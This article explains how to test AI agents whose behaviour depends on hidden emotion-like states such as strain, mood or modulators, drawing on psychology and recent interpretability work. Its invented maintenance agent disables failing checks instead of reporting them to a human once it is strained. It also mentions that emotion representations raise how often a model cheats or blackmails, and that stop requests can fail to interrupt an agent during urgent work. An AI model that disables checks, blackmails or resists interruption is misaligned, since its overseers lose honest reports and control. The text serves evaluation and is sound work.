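# Testing Agents Whose Behavior Depends on a Hidden Emotion-Like State

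## When the same input produces different actions

A software agent is a program that takes in information, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Many current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. A surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as running code or issuing a refund. Engineers usually test an agent by giving it a set of inputs and checking what it does with each one. This works well when the input alone determines the action, but less well when the action also depends on a hidden state, meaning information inside or attached to the agent that the evaluator does not see in the current input.

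An emotion-like state is an internal quantity that, like a mood or a sense of alarm, rises and falls with events, outlasts them and shifts many decisions at once. Other hidden states are more mundane, such as a counter that limits how often a program retries. Programmers have deliberately built emotion-like states into agents, and researchers have looked for something comparable inside language models. An agent with such a state can pass a test in the morning and fail the same test in the afternoon, with no change to its code, because of what happened in between.

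### Policies that depend on a state

In decision theory, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns a probability to each action a given the input x, written π(a | x). A state-conditioned policy also depends on the hidden state z, so the agent draws its action from π(a | x, z). After each step, an update rule computes the next state, z′ = f(z, x, a, o), where o is the outcome the agent observed. Both functions matter for testing, since π determines what the agent does in a given state and f determines which states it can reach.

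Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe language-model agents in nearly these terms in *The Token Not Taken*. Their agent's state consists of the user's goal, the conversation, retrieved memory, the available tools and the surroundings (files, databases, the clock). In each round, the model produces text, the program parses it into an action, a tool returns an observation, and an update rule combines all of it into the next state. A customer-support agent can therefore receive the same complaint twice, look up the order the first time and escalate the case the second.

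An evaluator who leaves z out sees only an average over states. Suppose an agent reports a failing safety check 99 percent of the time when calm and 10 percent of the time when strained, and is calm 95 percent of the time. Over a long log, its reporting rate is roughly 95 percent, so it looks slightly unreliable. In a test suite that restarts the agent before every test, and so only tests it when calm, the rate is 99 percent. An evaluator couldn't tell from either figure that the agent fails to report nine failures out of ten when strained.

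### A maintenance agent with a strain variable

In an invented example, a maintenance agent installs updates on a server and then runs checks. Its strain is a number s that starts at 0. A failed step sets s to 0.8s + 0.2, and a successful step sets it to 0.8s. At first the agent reports every failing check to a human. Once s rises above 0.7, it disables failing checks instead, until s falls below 0.4. The agent decides how to handle a check before the result of that step changes s.

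After n failures in a row from a fresh start, the strain is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Some histories and their results:

| History from a fresh start | Strain | Mode | Response to a failing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 failures | 0.590 | normal | reports it |
| 5 failures | 0.672 | normal | reports it |
| 6 failures | 0.738 | bad | disables it |
| 6 failures, 1 success | 0.590 | bad | disables it |
| 6 failures, 2 successes | 0.472 | bad | disables it |
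| 6 failures, 3 successes | 0.378 | normal | reports it |

A mode is a region of the hidden state in which the agent follows one recognizable pattern of behavior. For example, a tester could stage five failures in a row and see the agent behave well each time, but a sixth failure would change its behavior.

The two histories that end at a strain of 0.590 (the exact values differ only in the fourth decimal, too little to matter) lead to different actions. After four failures, the agent reports a failing check, but after six failures and a success, it disables one. The full hidden state is therefore the pair z = (s, m), where s is strain and m is the current mode. An engineer watching s live still couldn't predict the agent's next move when s is between 0.4 and 0.7. A mode starts at one level of strain and ends at another, which is called hysteresis, so the agent's next action depends on the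 path s took as well as its present value.

Hysteresis can keep two copies of the same agent behaving differently indefinitely, even on the same workload. When failures and successes alternate, the strain eventually swings between about 0.44 and 0.56. A fresh agent never reaches 0.7, so it never starts disabling checks. An agent that arrives with a strain of 0.738 keeps disabling them for as long as the pattern lasts, because its strain never falls below 0.4.

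The strain rule is exponential smoothing. Each step moves s one fifth of the way towards 1 after a failure or towards 0 after a success, so about half of an event's influence remains three steps later. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) added a similar variable to a language model. It had three components that psychologists use to describe emotion: valence (pleasant to unpleasant), arousal (excited to calm) and dominance (in control to powerless). A program estimated them from the wording of the dialogue and inserted the current values into the model's instructions at every turn. The scripted 25-turn conversation became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured path dependence as the area between the falling and recovering halves of the valence curve. The area was 4.36 with no momentum in the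 update rule, 6.85 with moderate momentum and 21.19 with high momentum. With high momentum, valence did not become positive again before the conversation ended.

The study was small, with a 7-billion-parameter model and five runs per condition. The no-momentum condition also used a smoothing weight of 1, which makes the state equal to the latest reading, so at least part of its 4.36 must come from the script or from feedback through the generated text, rather than from memory in the variable. The curves track the variable, not the agent's decisions, and the only test of behavior was a preliminary check that different settings changed the tone of a reply. Still, the experiment shows that it takes little code to give a language-model agent a state that lags behind events and can get stuck.

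### Two meanings of "the same input"

A language model can take in a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. The window can hold the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, tool output and the words the model has already produced in its current answer. The surrounding program assembles this text for each call. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish the model's context, which is the text that goes into one particular call, from the wider state of the agent.

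"The same input" can mean the same last message or the same whole context. If one user types "go ahead" after discussing backups and another types it after discussing deleting a database, their last messages are the same but their contexts differ. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) describes how a short prompt can stand for a request that the user built up over several earlier turns. It studies only what users wrote, and notes that measuring an effect on answers would require rerunning each final prompt with and without its history.

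Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, come closer to such a comparison. They gave models decision problems from student life, in Korean, and then returned a model's own earlier answer to it as context. In their newer group of models the rate at which decisions flipped was 0.385. It fell to 0.069 when the prompt made the models sort the material into facts, assumptions and evaluative signals and carry the sorted version forward. With that sorted state held fixed, decisions hardly varied at all, and Lee and Park conclude that most of the instability across turns arises while the state is being put together. (They label the evaluative signals "Emotion", but the label refers to value-laden content in the problem and has nothing to do with a mood of the model.)

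If "the same input" means the whole context, the earlier conversation is already part of x and cannot also be a hidden state. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to prove a limit on agents whose replies depend only on the public transcript and the newest message. When hosting Hangman, where the host must choose a secret word and answer guesses about it truthfully, such an agent cannot both keep the word out of the transcript and stay faithful to it, even if its replies are randomized. Suppose two words, w and w′, both fit the transcript. Some letter appears in only one of them or in different places in the two, so a guess of that letter requires one reply if the secret is w and another if it is w′. But the transcript is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same distribution of replies, which cannot match both required replies.

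Baldelli and colleagues then tested real systems by splitting the conversation into branches partway through a game. In one branch they asked the agent to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was a particular alternative that fitted equally well. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, because the interface discards their private reasoning between turns. Agents with a private working memory, which the program updated every turn and put back into the prompt, could keep the same word.

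An evaluator can use this result to narrow down why an agent's actions differ. If the last message is the same, the earlier conversation may be the cause. If the model's entire context is the same, including any private notes, the cause must be random sampling or some mechanism outside the context.

### Where the state can sit

State is easiest to inspect when it is an explicit variable in the surrounding program, like the maintenance agent's strain, which an engineer can read, set and log. External memory, such as a notes file or a database of past sessions, is nearly as accessible, but it may contain free text whose effect on the next action is hard to predict. State can also be held in the activations of recurrent networks, which feed some of their internal values from one step into the next, or in earlier text that remains in the context window. Evaluators of hosted models also have to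 account for the serving system. InfoQ (2025) reported on a routing error at the AI company Anthropic that affected 16 percent of requests to its model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Nothing in a user's context would have revealed the error.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. A language model represents each position in its text as a list of these numbers, transforms the list layer by layer, and uses the list at the last position to score every possible next piece of text. Most current language models are transformers, which keep no separate memory between calls. Attention lets each position use the activations at earlier positions, so earlier text can affect the output while it is still in the context window. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts to Claude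 Sonnet 4.5 about a couple planning an anniversary party. The prompts were identical except that one said things had been "really hard" lately and the other said "really good". In the later layers, the activations on the identical text still differed.

A probe reads a concept from those activations. One way to build a probe is to average a model's activations over many texts that involve the concept, subtract the average over comparable texts that don't, and keep the difference as a direction. The further new activations lie along that direction, the higher the reading. Sofroniew and colleagues built probes for emotion concepts in roughly this way, and *Lost with a Map* (2026) lists earlier work that reads task and dialogue variables from a model's internals. A high reading shows that the information is present, but not that the model's behavior depends on it.

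An experimenter can test whether an internal state affects behavior by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs and seeing whether its behavior changes. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities, computed a chess-style rating for each activity from the choices, and then steered on the words describing half of the activities. A "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Steering the maintenance agent is simpler, because the engineer knows that s is the number to change and can type in a new value.

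### What makes a state affect-like

Most hidden states have nothing to do with emotion. The most useful description of those that do comes from the study of animals. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) treats an emotion as a central state of the nervous system that is triggered by particular events and in turn causes behavior. It distinguishes this state from conscious feeling, which it treats as one possible effect of the state that some species may lack. It names four properties that such states share across species.

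Scalability means that the state comes in degrees, and a higher degree can bring a different kind of behavior. For example, a prey animal freezes when a predator is far away and flees when it is close. Valence means that the state is positive or negative, and opposite states tend to go with opposite behavior, such as approach and withdrawal. Persistence means that the state outlasts its cause. Fruit flies, for example, remain restless after repeated puffs of air have stopped. Generalization means that a state brought on in one situation changes responses in another. After experimenters shook honeybees hard, the bees reacted to an ambiguous smell as if something bad would follow. Anderson and Adolphs describe this structure as a fan-in from many causes to one state and a fan-out from that state to many effects.

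For testing, an affect-like state is a hidden quantity that influences many different decisions at once, varies in strength, outlasts its cause and is good or bad for the agent's goals. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* explains that animal researchers similarly write "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" to stay agnostic about whether the animal experiences anything.

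The maintenance agent's strain qualifies as an emotion-like state, though somewhat weakly. It is graded, it fades over several steps, and a high value means that things are going badly. Any failed step raises it, which gives it fan-in. Its fan-out is narrow, since it affects only how the agent handles checks, though it does so for every check on every task. This narrowness need not disqualify it. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* finds the fan-in and fan-out structure across species, but its extent varies considerably from one to another.

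The properties can also vary independently. *Examining affective structure in chickens* points out that some unpleasant events may have mild but long-lasting effects, while others have powerful but brief ones. In the strain rule, the 0.2 sets how strongly a single failure affects strain, and the 0.8 sets how long the effect lasts. A test that checks only for strong reactions right after a bad event would miss a weak one that builds up over a day.

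*Animal emotion* objects that definitions of this sort are prescriptive. Researchers choose which features of human emotion define the word, so their answer about which animals have emotions depends on that choice. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether flies are afraid, but it matters much less to a tester, who can treat each property as a practical warning. A graded state calls for tests at several levels. If the state persists, the cause of a failure may lie before the test began, and if the state generalizes, the cause may lie in a different task.

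Animal researchers also check these properties by observing behavior. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports that flies' movement in an open arena changed more after longer social isolation, sexual deprivation or mechanical shock, which is evidence of scalability. Most of the treatments had ended before measurement began, so the changes are also evidence of persistence. Anderson and Adolphs propose a stricter test for cases where an experimenter can manipulate the mechanism directly, and they illustrate it with the fruit fly's daily clock. Genetic changes to the central clock shifted the timing of several bodily rhythms together, while changes to a single output shifted only that output. Likewise, if an agent has a central affect-like state, changing it should change several kinds of behavior in parallel.

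### Sampling, triggers, personas and context

Besides a hidden mood, four things can make an agent act differently on what looks like the same input, and each has a borderline case that resembles such a mood.

Random sampling is the most common reason the same input produces different actions. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the system usually draws one at random. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent looks up the order with probability 0.637 and escalates the case with probability 0.202, so it would escalate in about one run in five even if its state never changed. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across the options. Halving it in the example raises the probability of a lookup to 0.869, and at temperature zero the system takes the highest-scoring option. Sampling draws independently on each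 run, whereas a persistent state tends to produce a stretch of one behavior followed by a stretch of another.

Variation at temperature zero is the hard case. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (the pieces of text a model generates); then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied with server traffic because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Once the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. Server load is invisible to the user, lasts for a while and affects every answer, so it counts as a hidden state of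 the serving system. It isn't affect-like, because it is neither good nor bad for the agent's goals.

This noise also affects agents' scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that one coding model scored anywhere from 18.2 to 21.4 percent in repeated runs with identical settings at temperature zero. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a test of clinical agents, sensibly began with twenty identical calls in each of eighteen conditions to measure how much the serving system varied before attributing any difference to the agent. The temperature-zero conditions always returned a single answer when requests were sent one at a time, but four out of twelve returned more than one when the machine was handling other traffic.

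A trigger phrase is text that switches an agent's behavior whenever it appears. Unlike an affect-like state, it has one specific cause and an effect that is either on or off, and the effect normally ends when the phrase leaves the context. The two are harder to tell apart when the effect continues after the trigger is gone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an accidental case in the company's coding agent in the spring of 2026. The engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug made the program delete it on every later turn of that session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Two users could have typed the same message and received different behavior because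 one had earlier left the session for more than an hour. This hidden mode persisted, but it had a single cause and no valence. Code review, automated tests and the company's own daily use failed to catch the bug, and at first neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the users' complaints.

A persona is a character that training or instructions give to a model. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the AI assistant to a character it writes. A persona is a stable disposition, whereas an affect-like state changes with events. The two are hard to tell apart when the instructions describe a character who changes, such as an engineer who grows more desperate with every failure. The persona then supplies the update rule f, and the failures in the transcript determine the current value of z. An evaluator can separate them by keeping the instructions fixed and varying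 the number of failures.

Ordinary use of context is the hardest to tell apart from an affect-like state, because a competent agent should respond to what has happened. If the maintenance agent has seen the same check fail six times on software that plainly works, the check may well be broken, and disabling it could be reasonable. An effect that spreads to matters the failures give no information about would point to an affect-like state, as with the shaken bees and the smell. So an evaluator might let the agent fail six times at installing a printer driver and then give it a failing check on an unrelated database. This test is inconclusive if the two systems share a network, since a network fault could explain both problems, so the evaluator has to choose failures that carry no information about the next task.

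## Emotions as interrupts and as global settings in designed agents

Long before language models, researchers worked out why an agent with several goals might need an emotion-like state, and some of them programmed one. Their designs use the state in one of two ways, and an evaluator needs different tests for each. An interrupt halts the current activity and passes control to another process. A modulator changes how the agent does everything, for example how long it deliberates, without choosing an action.

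### Why a busy agent needs interrupts

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thinking is tied to emotion and serves many motives at once, while computer programs had no emotions and only one goal. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, answered by deriving something like emotion from the problems a processor with limited attention faces.

The argument starts from the premise that the mind is a serial processor. It can work on only about seven familiar symbols in a tenth of a second, and anything more complicated takes a sequence of such steps. Parallel parts wouldn't remove the limit, because parts that depend on one another need a coordinator, which has to be serial. A serial processor can run on a hierarchy of routines that all serve the goal at the top. For example, to walk to the 1400 block, it repeats "walk a block" and "cross an intersection"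 until it arrives.

But an organism has several needs, so it must be able to stop one goal and turn to another. Simon gives four conditions for stopping: the agent has reached the goal, it has a result that is good enough, it has run out of time (impatience), or it has tried a set of methods without success (discouragement). New goals can wait in a queue if the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each arises well before it becomes critical. For example, an animal has to get hungry early enough to find food before its reserves run out.

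In an unpredictable world, some needs arise too late to be handled through the queue. Part of the system must therefore keep checking for urgent conditions, either in parallel with the main task or by taking frequent short turns on the processor. That part must also be able to interrupt the running program, which the agent may later resume or abandon. Simon identifies this interrupt mechanism with much of what people call emotion.

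The case for interrupts is strong, but their link to emotion rests on separate evidence that sudden, intense stimuli disrupt people's brain activity, arouse their bodies and come with reports of feeling. Even Simon doubts that the theory covers the emotion of listening to music. An engineer can accept the need for interrupts without settling how they relate to emotion.

Two of the stopping conditions, discouragement and impatience, can look like moods to an outside observer because both make an agent act differently after a run of failures. But an agent needs only a counter for discouragement and a clock for impatience. Each makes the agent drop one goal and needn't affect the next. If the maintenance agent from the previous section gave up on a printer driver after six attempts and then handled a database check normally, a counter would explain its behavior.

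Interrupts can change with experience. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off conversation to watch the road, but rarely needs to once skilled. Learning can also make responses worse. If an interrupt fires and the response fails, the next response may be hastier and less suitable. A test result for an agent that learns can therefore go out of date.

### A signal that sets a mode and holds it

An interrupt explains why an emotion starts suddenly, but not why it continues after the emergency is over. Pfeifer's *A computer simulation approach to the study of emotional behavior* describes FEELER, an early program whose emotions persist in a simple way. In one example, FEELER is carrying out a plan to catch a plane when its taxi gets a flat tire. The interrupt raises the program's arousal by an amount that depends on surprise multiplied by importance, so a surprising but trivial event has little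 effect. If a person caused the bad situation and was in control of it, a rule generates anger at that person. Another rule makes an already angry program angry at whoever appears next, even someone who had nothing to do with the tire. Anger fades with time, and one rule sets the goal of counting to ten to let the anger fade.

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) gives a more general account of how a state can spread and last. It treats the mind as a collection of partly independent processors, each with its own goal. The processors exchange structured messages, which can represent facts, instructions or results, and emotion signals, which have no such content. Emotion signals spread through the whole system like hormones, switching some processors on and others off. This puts the system into a mode, and the signals keep it there.

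Someone watching television alone in an empty house may hear a door open. The fright stops the viewing and prepares the person to escape, and wariness continues for a while afterwards. The theory proposes five basic modes, each tied to a point at which a plan's prospects change:

| Mode | What starts it | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Steps towards the goal are succeeding | Continue, adjusting the plan as needed |
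| Sadness | A major plan fails or a goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stop, watch carefully or escape |
| Anger | An obstacle frustrates the current plan | Try harder or attack |
| Disgust | Something violates a goal about taste | Reject it or withdraw |

Oatley and Johnson-Laird chose these five modes partly because people across cultures recognize the matching facial expressions. But they think later evidence might change the number. The modes tend to inhibit one another, although a system can swing between two. Each mode favors a small set of goals and actions and leaves the agent some choice among them. So if a frustrated agent retries a step on one run and attacks an obstacle on the next, it may be in the same mode both times.

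Because the signal has no content, it carries no information about what set it off. A person can feel uneasy without knowing why, and has to work out the cause separately. This would explain why a bad mood affects unrelated tasks, as in FEELER's anger at bystanders.

The theory also predicts that an agent stays in the happy mode when its plan hits a problem it can fix with the resources it has. A negative mode begins only when the agent can't fix the problem that way, or when the problem threatens its survival or sets its goals against each other. For example, an experienced programmer can enjoy a session full of bugs, while a novice becomes distressed when the computer is waiting for input and they don't know what to type. If agents work similarly, an evaluator could stage fifty easy failures without ever triggering the negative mode they want to test. But the theory is a proposal about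 people, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird acknowledge that someone would need to simulate the system before they could fully specify how it works.

### Alarms and whether emotion is a component

The philosopher Aaron Sloman extended the idea of an interrupt to a global alarm. *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management* (Sloman, 1998) proposed an agent with reactive processes that respond directly, deliberative processes that plan, "meta-management" that oversees the agent's own thinking, and one or more such alarms. An alarm takes input from many parts of the agent, matches it against simple patterns and can rapidly reorganize the whole system. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) calls such a process "fast and therefore relatively stupid". It acts before the agent can check whether the danger is real, so an evaluator should test the agent in harmless situations that resemble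 the alarm's patterns and in dangerous ones that don't.

An agent with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs processes that can interrupt one another, and when they do, the agent may enter a state that people would call emotional. Sloman regards that state as a side effect, and this design has no emotion module. Intelligence may require the interrupt mechanism without requiring the emotional state. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio noted that frontal lobe damage impairs both emotion and intelligence, but Sloman argues that both could depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other.

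Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, had already disputed earlier versions of this view. They propose making emotion a component that coordinates the agent's layers and guides the agent through situations its designer didn't foresee. Without such a component, they argue, the designer has to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. They also cite evidence that positive moods help people learn and solve problems, an effect that is hard to explain by alarms and conflicts over resources.

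Alvarado and colleagues argue more convincingly for a central coordinator than for calling it emotion. They acknowledge that a designer could rename the coordinating process without changing its function, and that naming a variable "anger" doesn't make it emotional. They also quote Sloman's complaint that global variables such as a "degree of fear" give only the appearance of emotion. The maintenance agent's strain would be a clear example.

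The dispute affects where an evaluator should look for the state. If the state is a component, the evaluator can find it, read it and set it, but if it emerges from a conflict between processes, there may be no single value to read, and the evaluator has to recreate the conflict. In that second case, not finding a fear variable in the code would be poor evidence that the agent has no fear-like mode.

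Emotions can also lie dormant. Sloman describes grief as a disposition that surfaces in response to a reminder or when more pressing demands subside. An agent with such a disposition might behave well throughout a busy test but badly once the work stops, so at least some tests should include idle time.

### Modulators in Psi and MicroPsi

Psi theory, developed by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, treats emotions as settings. *PSI* (2013) presents the theory as a formal model of thinking, motivation and emotion built around five basic human needs. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach extended the theory in a system called MicroPsi, in which each need resembles a tank that gradually empties. Satisfying the need refills the tank, and setbacks can drain it faster.

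In one version of MicroPsi, a need with value v between 0 (empty) and 1 (full) produces an urge of strength w(1 − v)², where w is the need's weight. With a weight of 1, the urge is 0.25 when v is 0.5, 0.56 when v is 0.25, and 1 when v is 0. Urgency is separate and grows as the time left to satisfy the need runs out, so a weak need can be urgent if the opportunity to satisfy it is about to pass.

Urges and urgency together determine the modulators. Arousal rises with both and makes the agent react faster and more strongly. The resolution level controls how much detail the agent considers. A stronger urge behind the current goal raises it, and greater urgency lowers it, which makes the agent faster but less accurate. The selection threshold controls how easily another goal can displace the current one. Each modulator moves gradually towards its new value, at a rate the designer can set, and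 returns to a baseline over time.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) adapts these ideas to conversational agents and distinguishes needs, which determine what the agent pursues, from modulators, which determine how it pursues it. This distinction is useful, but modulators can still cause harm. For example, an agent in a hurry can keep the goal of updating a server and still do harm by considering too few of the consequences.

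A modulator can also control an interrupt. As *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) explains, MicroPsi's selection threshold determines whether a new urge can interrupt the current activity. The threshold rises when the current goal is strong and urgent, and falls when the agent is doing badly. Suppose it is 0.5 in a relaxed agent and 0.8 in one absorbed in an urgent task. A new urge of 0.6 would interrupt the first agent but not the second. If a human's request to stop were treated as just another urge, it would be least likely to interrupt the agent during its most urgent work.

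Designers have good reason to build in some of this hysteresis deliberately. Bryson argues in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* that the lasting chemical states behind emotions and drives survive in higher animals because they prevent dithering between goals. Without such states, an agent that was equally hungry and thirsty might take one step towards food and the next towards water. Removing an agent's hysteresis could therefore introduce dithering.

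### A gradual mood with sharp effects

A robot described in Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, shows how a modulator enters a decision. The robot has to find its way, and must decide whether to ask for directions in a place so noisy that it often fails to understand speech. It keeps two mood values between 0 and 1. Each success raises the positive value P by a fixed fraction of the distance left to 1, each failure does the same to the negative value N, and both decay over time. The robot calculates the value of asking as

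(1 + P² − N²) × p × b − c,

where p is the probability of success, b the benefit and c the cost. It asks if the result is positive. A bad mood makes every benefit look smaller.

With a fraction of 0.2 and no decay, N after n failures in a row is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, the same curve as the maintenance agent's strain. If P is 0, the robot stops asking once 1 − N² drops below the ratio of the cost to the expected benefit p × b. For three invented costs, that gives:

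| Cost as a share of expected benefit | Failures before the robot stops asking |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 |
| 50 percent | 6 |
| 80 percent | 3 |

The mood changes smoothly, but each choice flips at a specific mood value that depends on the stakes. A modulator can therefore change behavior abruptly, which looks like an interrupt from outside. Comparing several decisions reveals the difference, because a modulator's single mood value affects all of them and close decisions flip first.

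Scheutz also simulated 20 failures followed by 100 steps of decay. Enough of the negative mood remained for the robot to give up sooner the next time. Failures at other tasks also lower the mood, even if they have no bearing on speech recognition. Scheutz accepts this limitation and treats mood as a substitute when the agent lacks better records of what works.

### Testing a jump and testing a slope

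Evaluators should test an interrupt just above and just below its threshold. Suppose the maintenance agent had an alarm that stopped its current work when free disk space fell below 10 gigabytes. An evaluator would try 11 gigabytes and 9, because a test at 50 would show nothing about the alarm, and a test at 1 wouldn't show whether it fired as soon as space fell below 10.

An alarm that is harmless between tasks can be dangerous in the middle of one. For example, an update might consist of taking the server offline, installing the software, checking it and going back online. The alarm could interrupt the update in any of the three gaps between these steps, and the server is offline in all three. If the agent behaves consistently, testing both sides of the threshold in each gap takes six runs. The evaluator should also check whether the agent resumes the update, starts again, or forgets it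 and leaves the server offline.

Some runs should keep the alarm condition going, because a single brief alarm would not show whether repeated alarms keep the agent from fixing the problem. Simon points out that a persistent stimulus can repeatedly interrupt the response it has just triggered, so the organism never deals with the problem. For example, an agent whose disk stays full might start to delete old logs, receive the alarm again and start over.

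A modulator can't be tested in just one place, so an evaluator has to compare several kinds of decision at several settings. Small changes take many runs to detect. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, an evaluator needs about 430 runs at each setting to distinguish a 95 percent rate of reporting failed checks from a 90 percent rate, but only about 25 to distinguish 95 percent from 65 percent. It makes sense to begin with the extreme settings, where the effect is likely to be largest. Settings in between still need some tests, because different influences can have opposite effects on behavior, as strength and urgency do on MicroPsi's resolution level.

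If the modulator also moves an interrupt's threshold, the evaluator has to combine the two kinds of test. Doing the six disk-space runs with both a calm agent and a highly focused one takes twelve runs in total, and the two agents may need different disk levels to bracket their thresholds.

A version of the agent without the modulator is a useful control. Scheutz recommends running agents with and without an affective mechanism on the same tasks, while varying the mechanism's parameters over their whole range. Scheutz's aim is to learn whether the mechanism justifies the computation it requires, but the same comparison can show whether it makes harmful actions more common. The result applies only to the tasks and environments tested.

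### A mood kept outside a language model

Subaharan's experiment, introduced in the previous section, gave a language model an external modulator of this kind. The modulator was a stored record of valence, arousal and dominance that a program updated after every turn.

If a is the stored state and r the latest reading, the first-order rule is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + α(rₜ − aₜ).

A small α makes the state change slowly. With the experiment's α of 1, the rule reduces to aₜ₊₁ = rₜ. The second-order rule adds a velocity u, which gives the state momentum:

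uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(rₜ − aₜ)
aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁.

The closer μ is to 1, the longer the state keeps moving in its current direction. Recovery meant that valence rose above zero after reaching its lowest value and before the 25-turn script ended.

| Condition | Hysteresis area | Runs that recovered | Turn of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored state | 0 | 0 of 5 | none |
| First-order, μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 | 14 |
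| Second-order, μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 | 14 |
| Second-order, μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 | none |

Without a stored state, valence failed to recover because it hovered near zero and never clearly fell, whereas at μ = 0.95 it fell and stayed down.

The equations help explain the second case. Combining them gives aₜ₊₁ = 2μaₜ − μaₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)rₜ, which describes a damped oscillation. Its natural period is about 14 turns at μ = 0.8 and 28 turns at μ = 0.95. The high-momentum state therefore takes longer than the whole conversation to complete one cycle, and Subaharan acknowledges that it might recover in a longer conversation. An evaluator who stopped at turn 25 couldn't tell whether the mood would eventually end.

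The timing of the recoveries is harder to explain. If the reading had been −1 throughout the hostile turns and +1 from turn 14 onwards, valence would have become positive at about turn 16 with moderate momentum and turn 21 with high momentum. In the experiment, the moderate condition recovered as soon as the script turned conciliatory and the high-momentum condition never recovered, so the readings can't have followed this pattern.

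One likely reason is how the program took them. It ran VADER, a sentiment tool based on a list of scored words, on text that included both the user's message and the model's reply. A hostile user could therefore lower the agent's supposed mood even if the agent stayed calm. The other two scales add little because all three came from the same word scores. Arousal was the strength of the sentiment, and dominance was the positive score minus the negative one.

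Feedback probably also contributed. The first-order state is only a delayed reading, yet it dipped during the hostile phase, while readings in the condition without a stored state stayed near zero. The main difference between the two conditions is that the first-order program gave the model its current mood. The model could then write in that mood, and the word list would score the text and pass the score back.

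The hysteresis figures also need care, because an agent with no memory can produce a non-zero area between the falling and recovering parts of its valence curve. If its readings went from 0 to −1 and then from −1 to 0.5, subtracting the first pair from the second would give −1 and 1.5, which add up to 0.5. The area therefore depends on how the conversation unfolds as well as on the agent's memory. Subaharan says the area is zero "by construction" in the condition without a stored state, so that result doesn't show that the measure gives zero for real memoryless agents. A more direct test would raise the hostility of the input step by step, lower it again, and compare the agent's state at matching levels of hostility.

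The larger areas at higher momentum are still good evidence that momentum changed the path of the stored state, since the script was the same. They aren't evidence about harmful actions, because the agent couldn't take any. In MicroPsi, modulators and goals are separate parts of the program, but here the mood reached the model as text in its prompt, alongside the conversation. A low valence could therefore change more than the model's manner. To test this, an evaluator would have to give the agent real choices, such as whether to report a failing check, and compare what it chooses at different mood values.

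## Whether language models carry an emotion-like state

Training can lead an ordinary language model to learn something like a mood variable, even though no programmer writes one into it. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents emotions predicts better. Developers then train the model to write the replies of one character, the AI assistant. In situations this training doesn't cover, the model can draw on what it learned about people.

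In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues examined what this training had produced in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found internal representations of emotion concepts that change the model's behavior, including how often it cheats and blackmails. They did not find a mood that the model holds from one moment to the next. Evaluators therefore have a state to worry about, and the lack of evidence for a lasting mood determines how they can recreate it.

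### How stories become emotion vectors

For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", the researchers had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through events and behavior. They checked a sample of 300 stories by hand. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations at every layer, and averaged them within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

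Let mₑ be the average activation over all stories about emotion e, and m the average over all the emotions. The raw emotion vector is

vₑ = mₑ − m.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. Other confounds can survive it, so the researchers also ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the directions in which those activations varied most, took enough of them to account for half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector. If u₁ to uₖ are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

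vₑ − (vₑ·u₁)u₁ − … − (vₑ·uₖ)uₖ.

The cleaned vector no longer responds to the kinds of variation that dominate neutral text. The main results also held without this cleaning. The researchers usually took measurements at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

### What the vectors respond to

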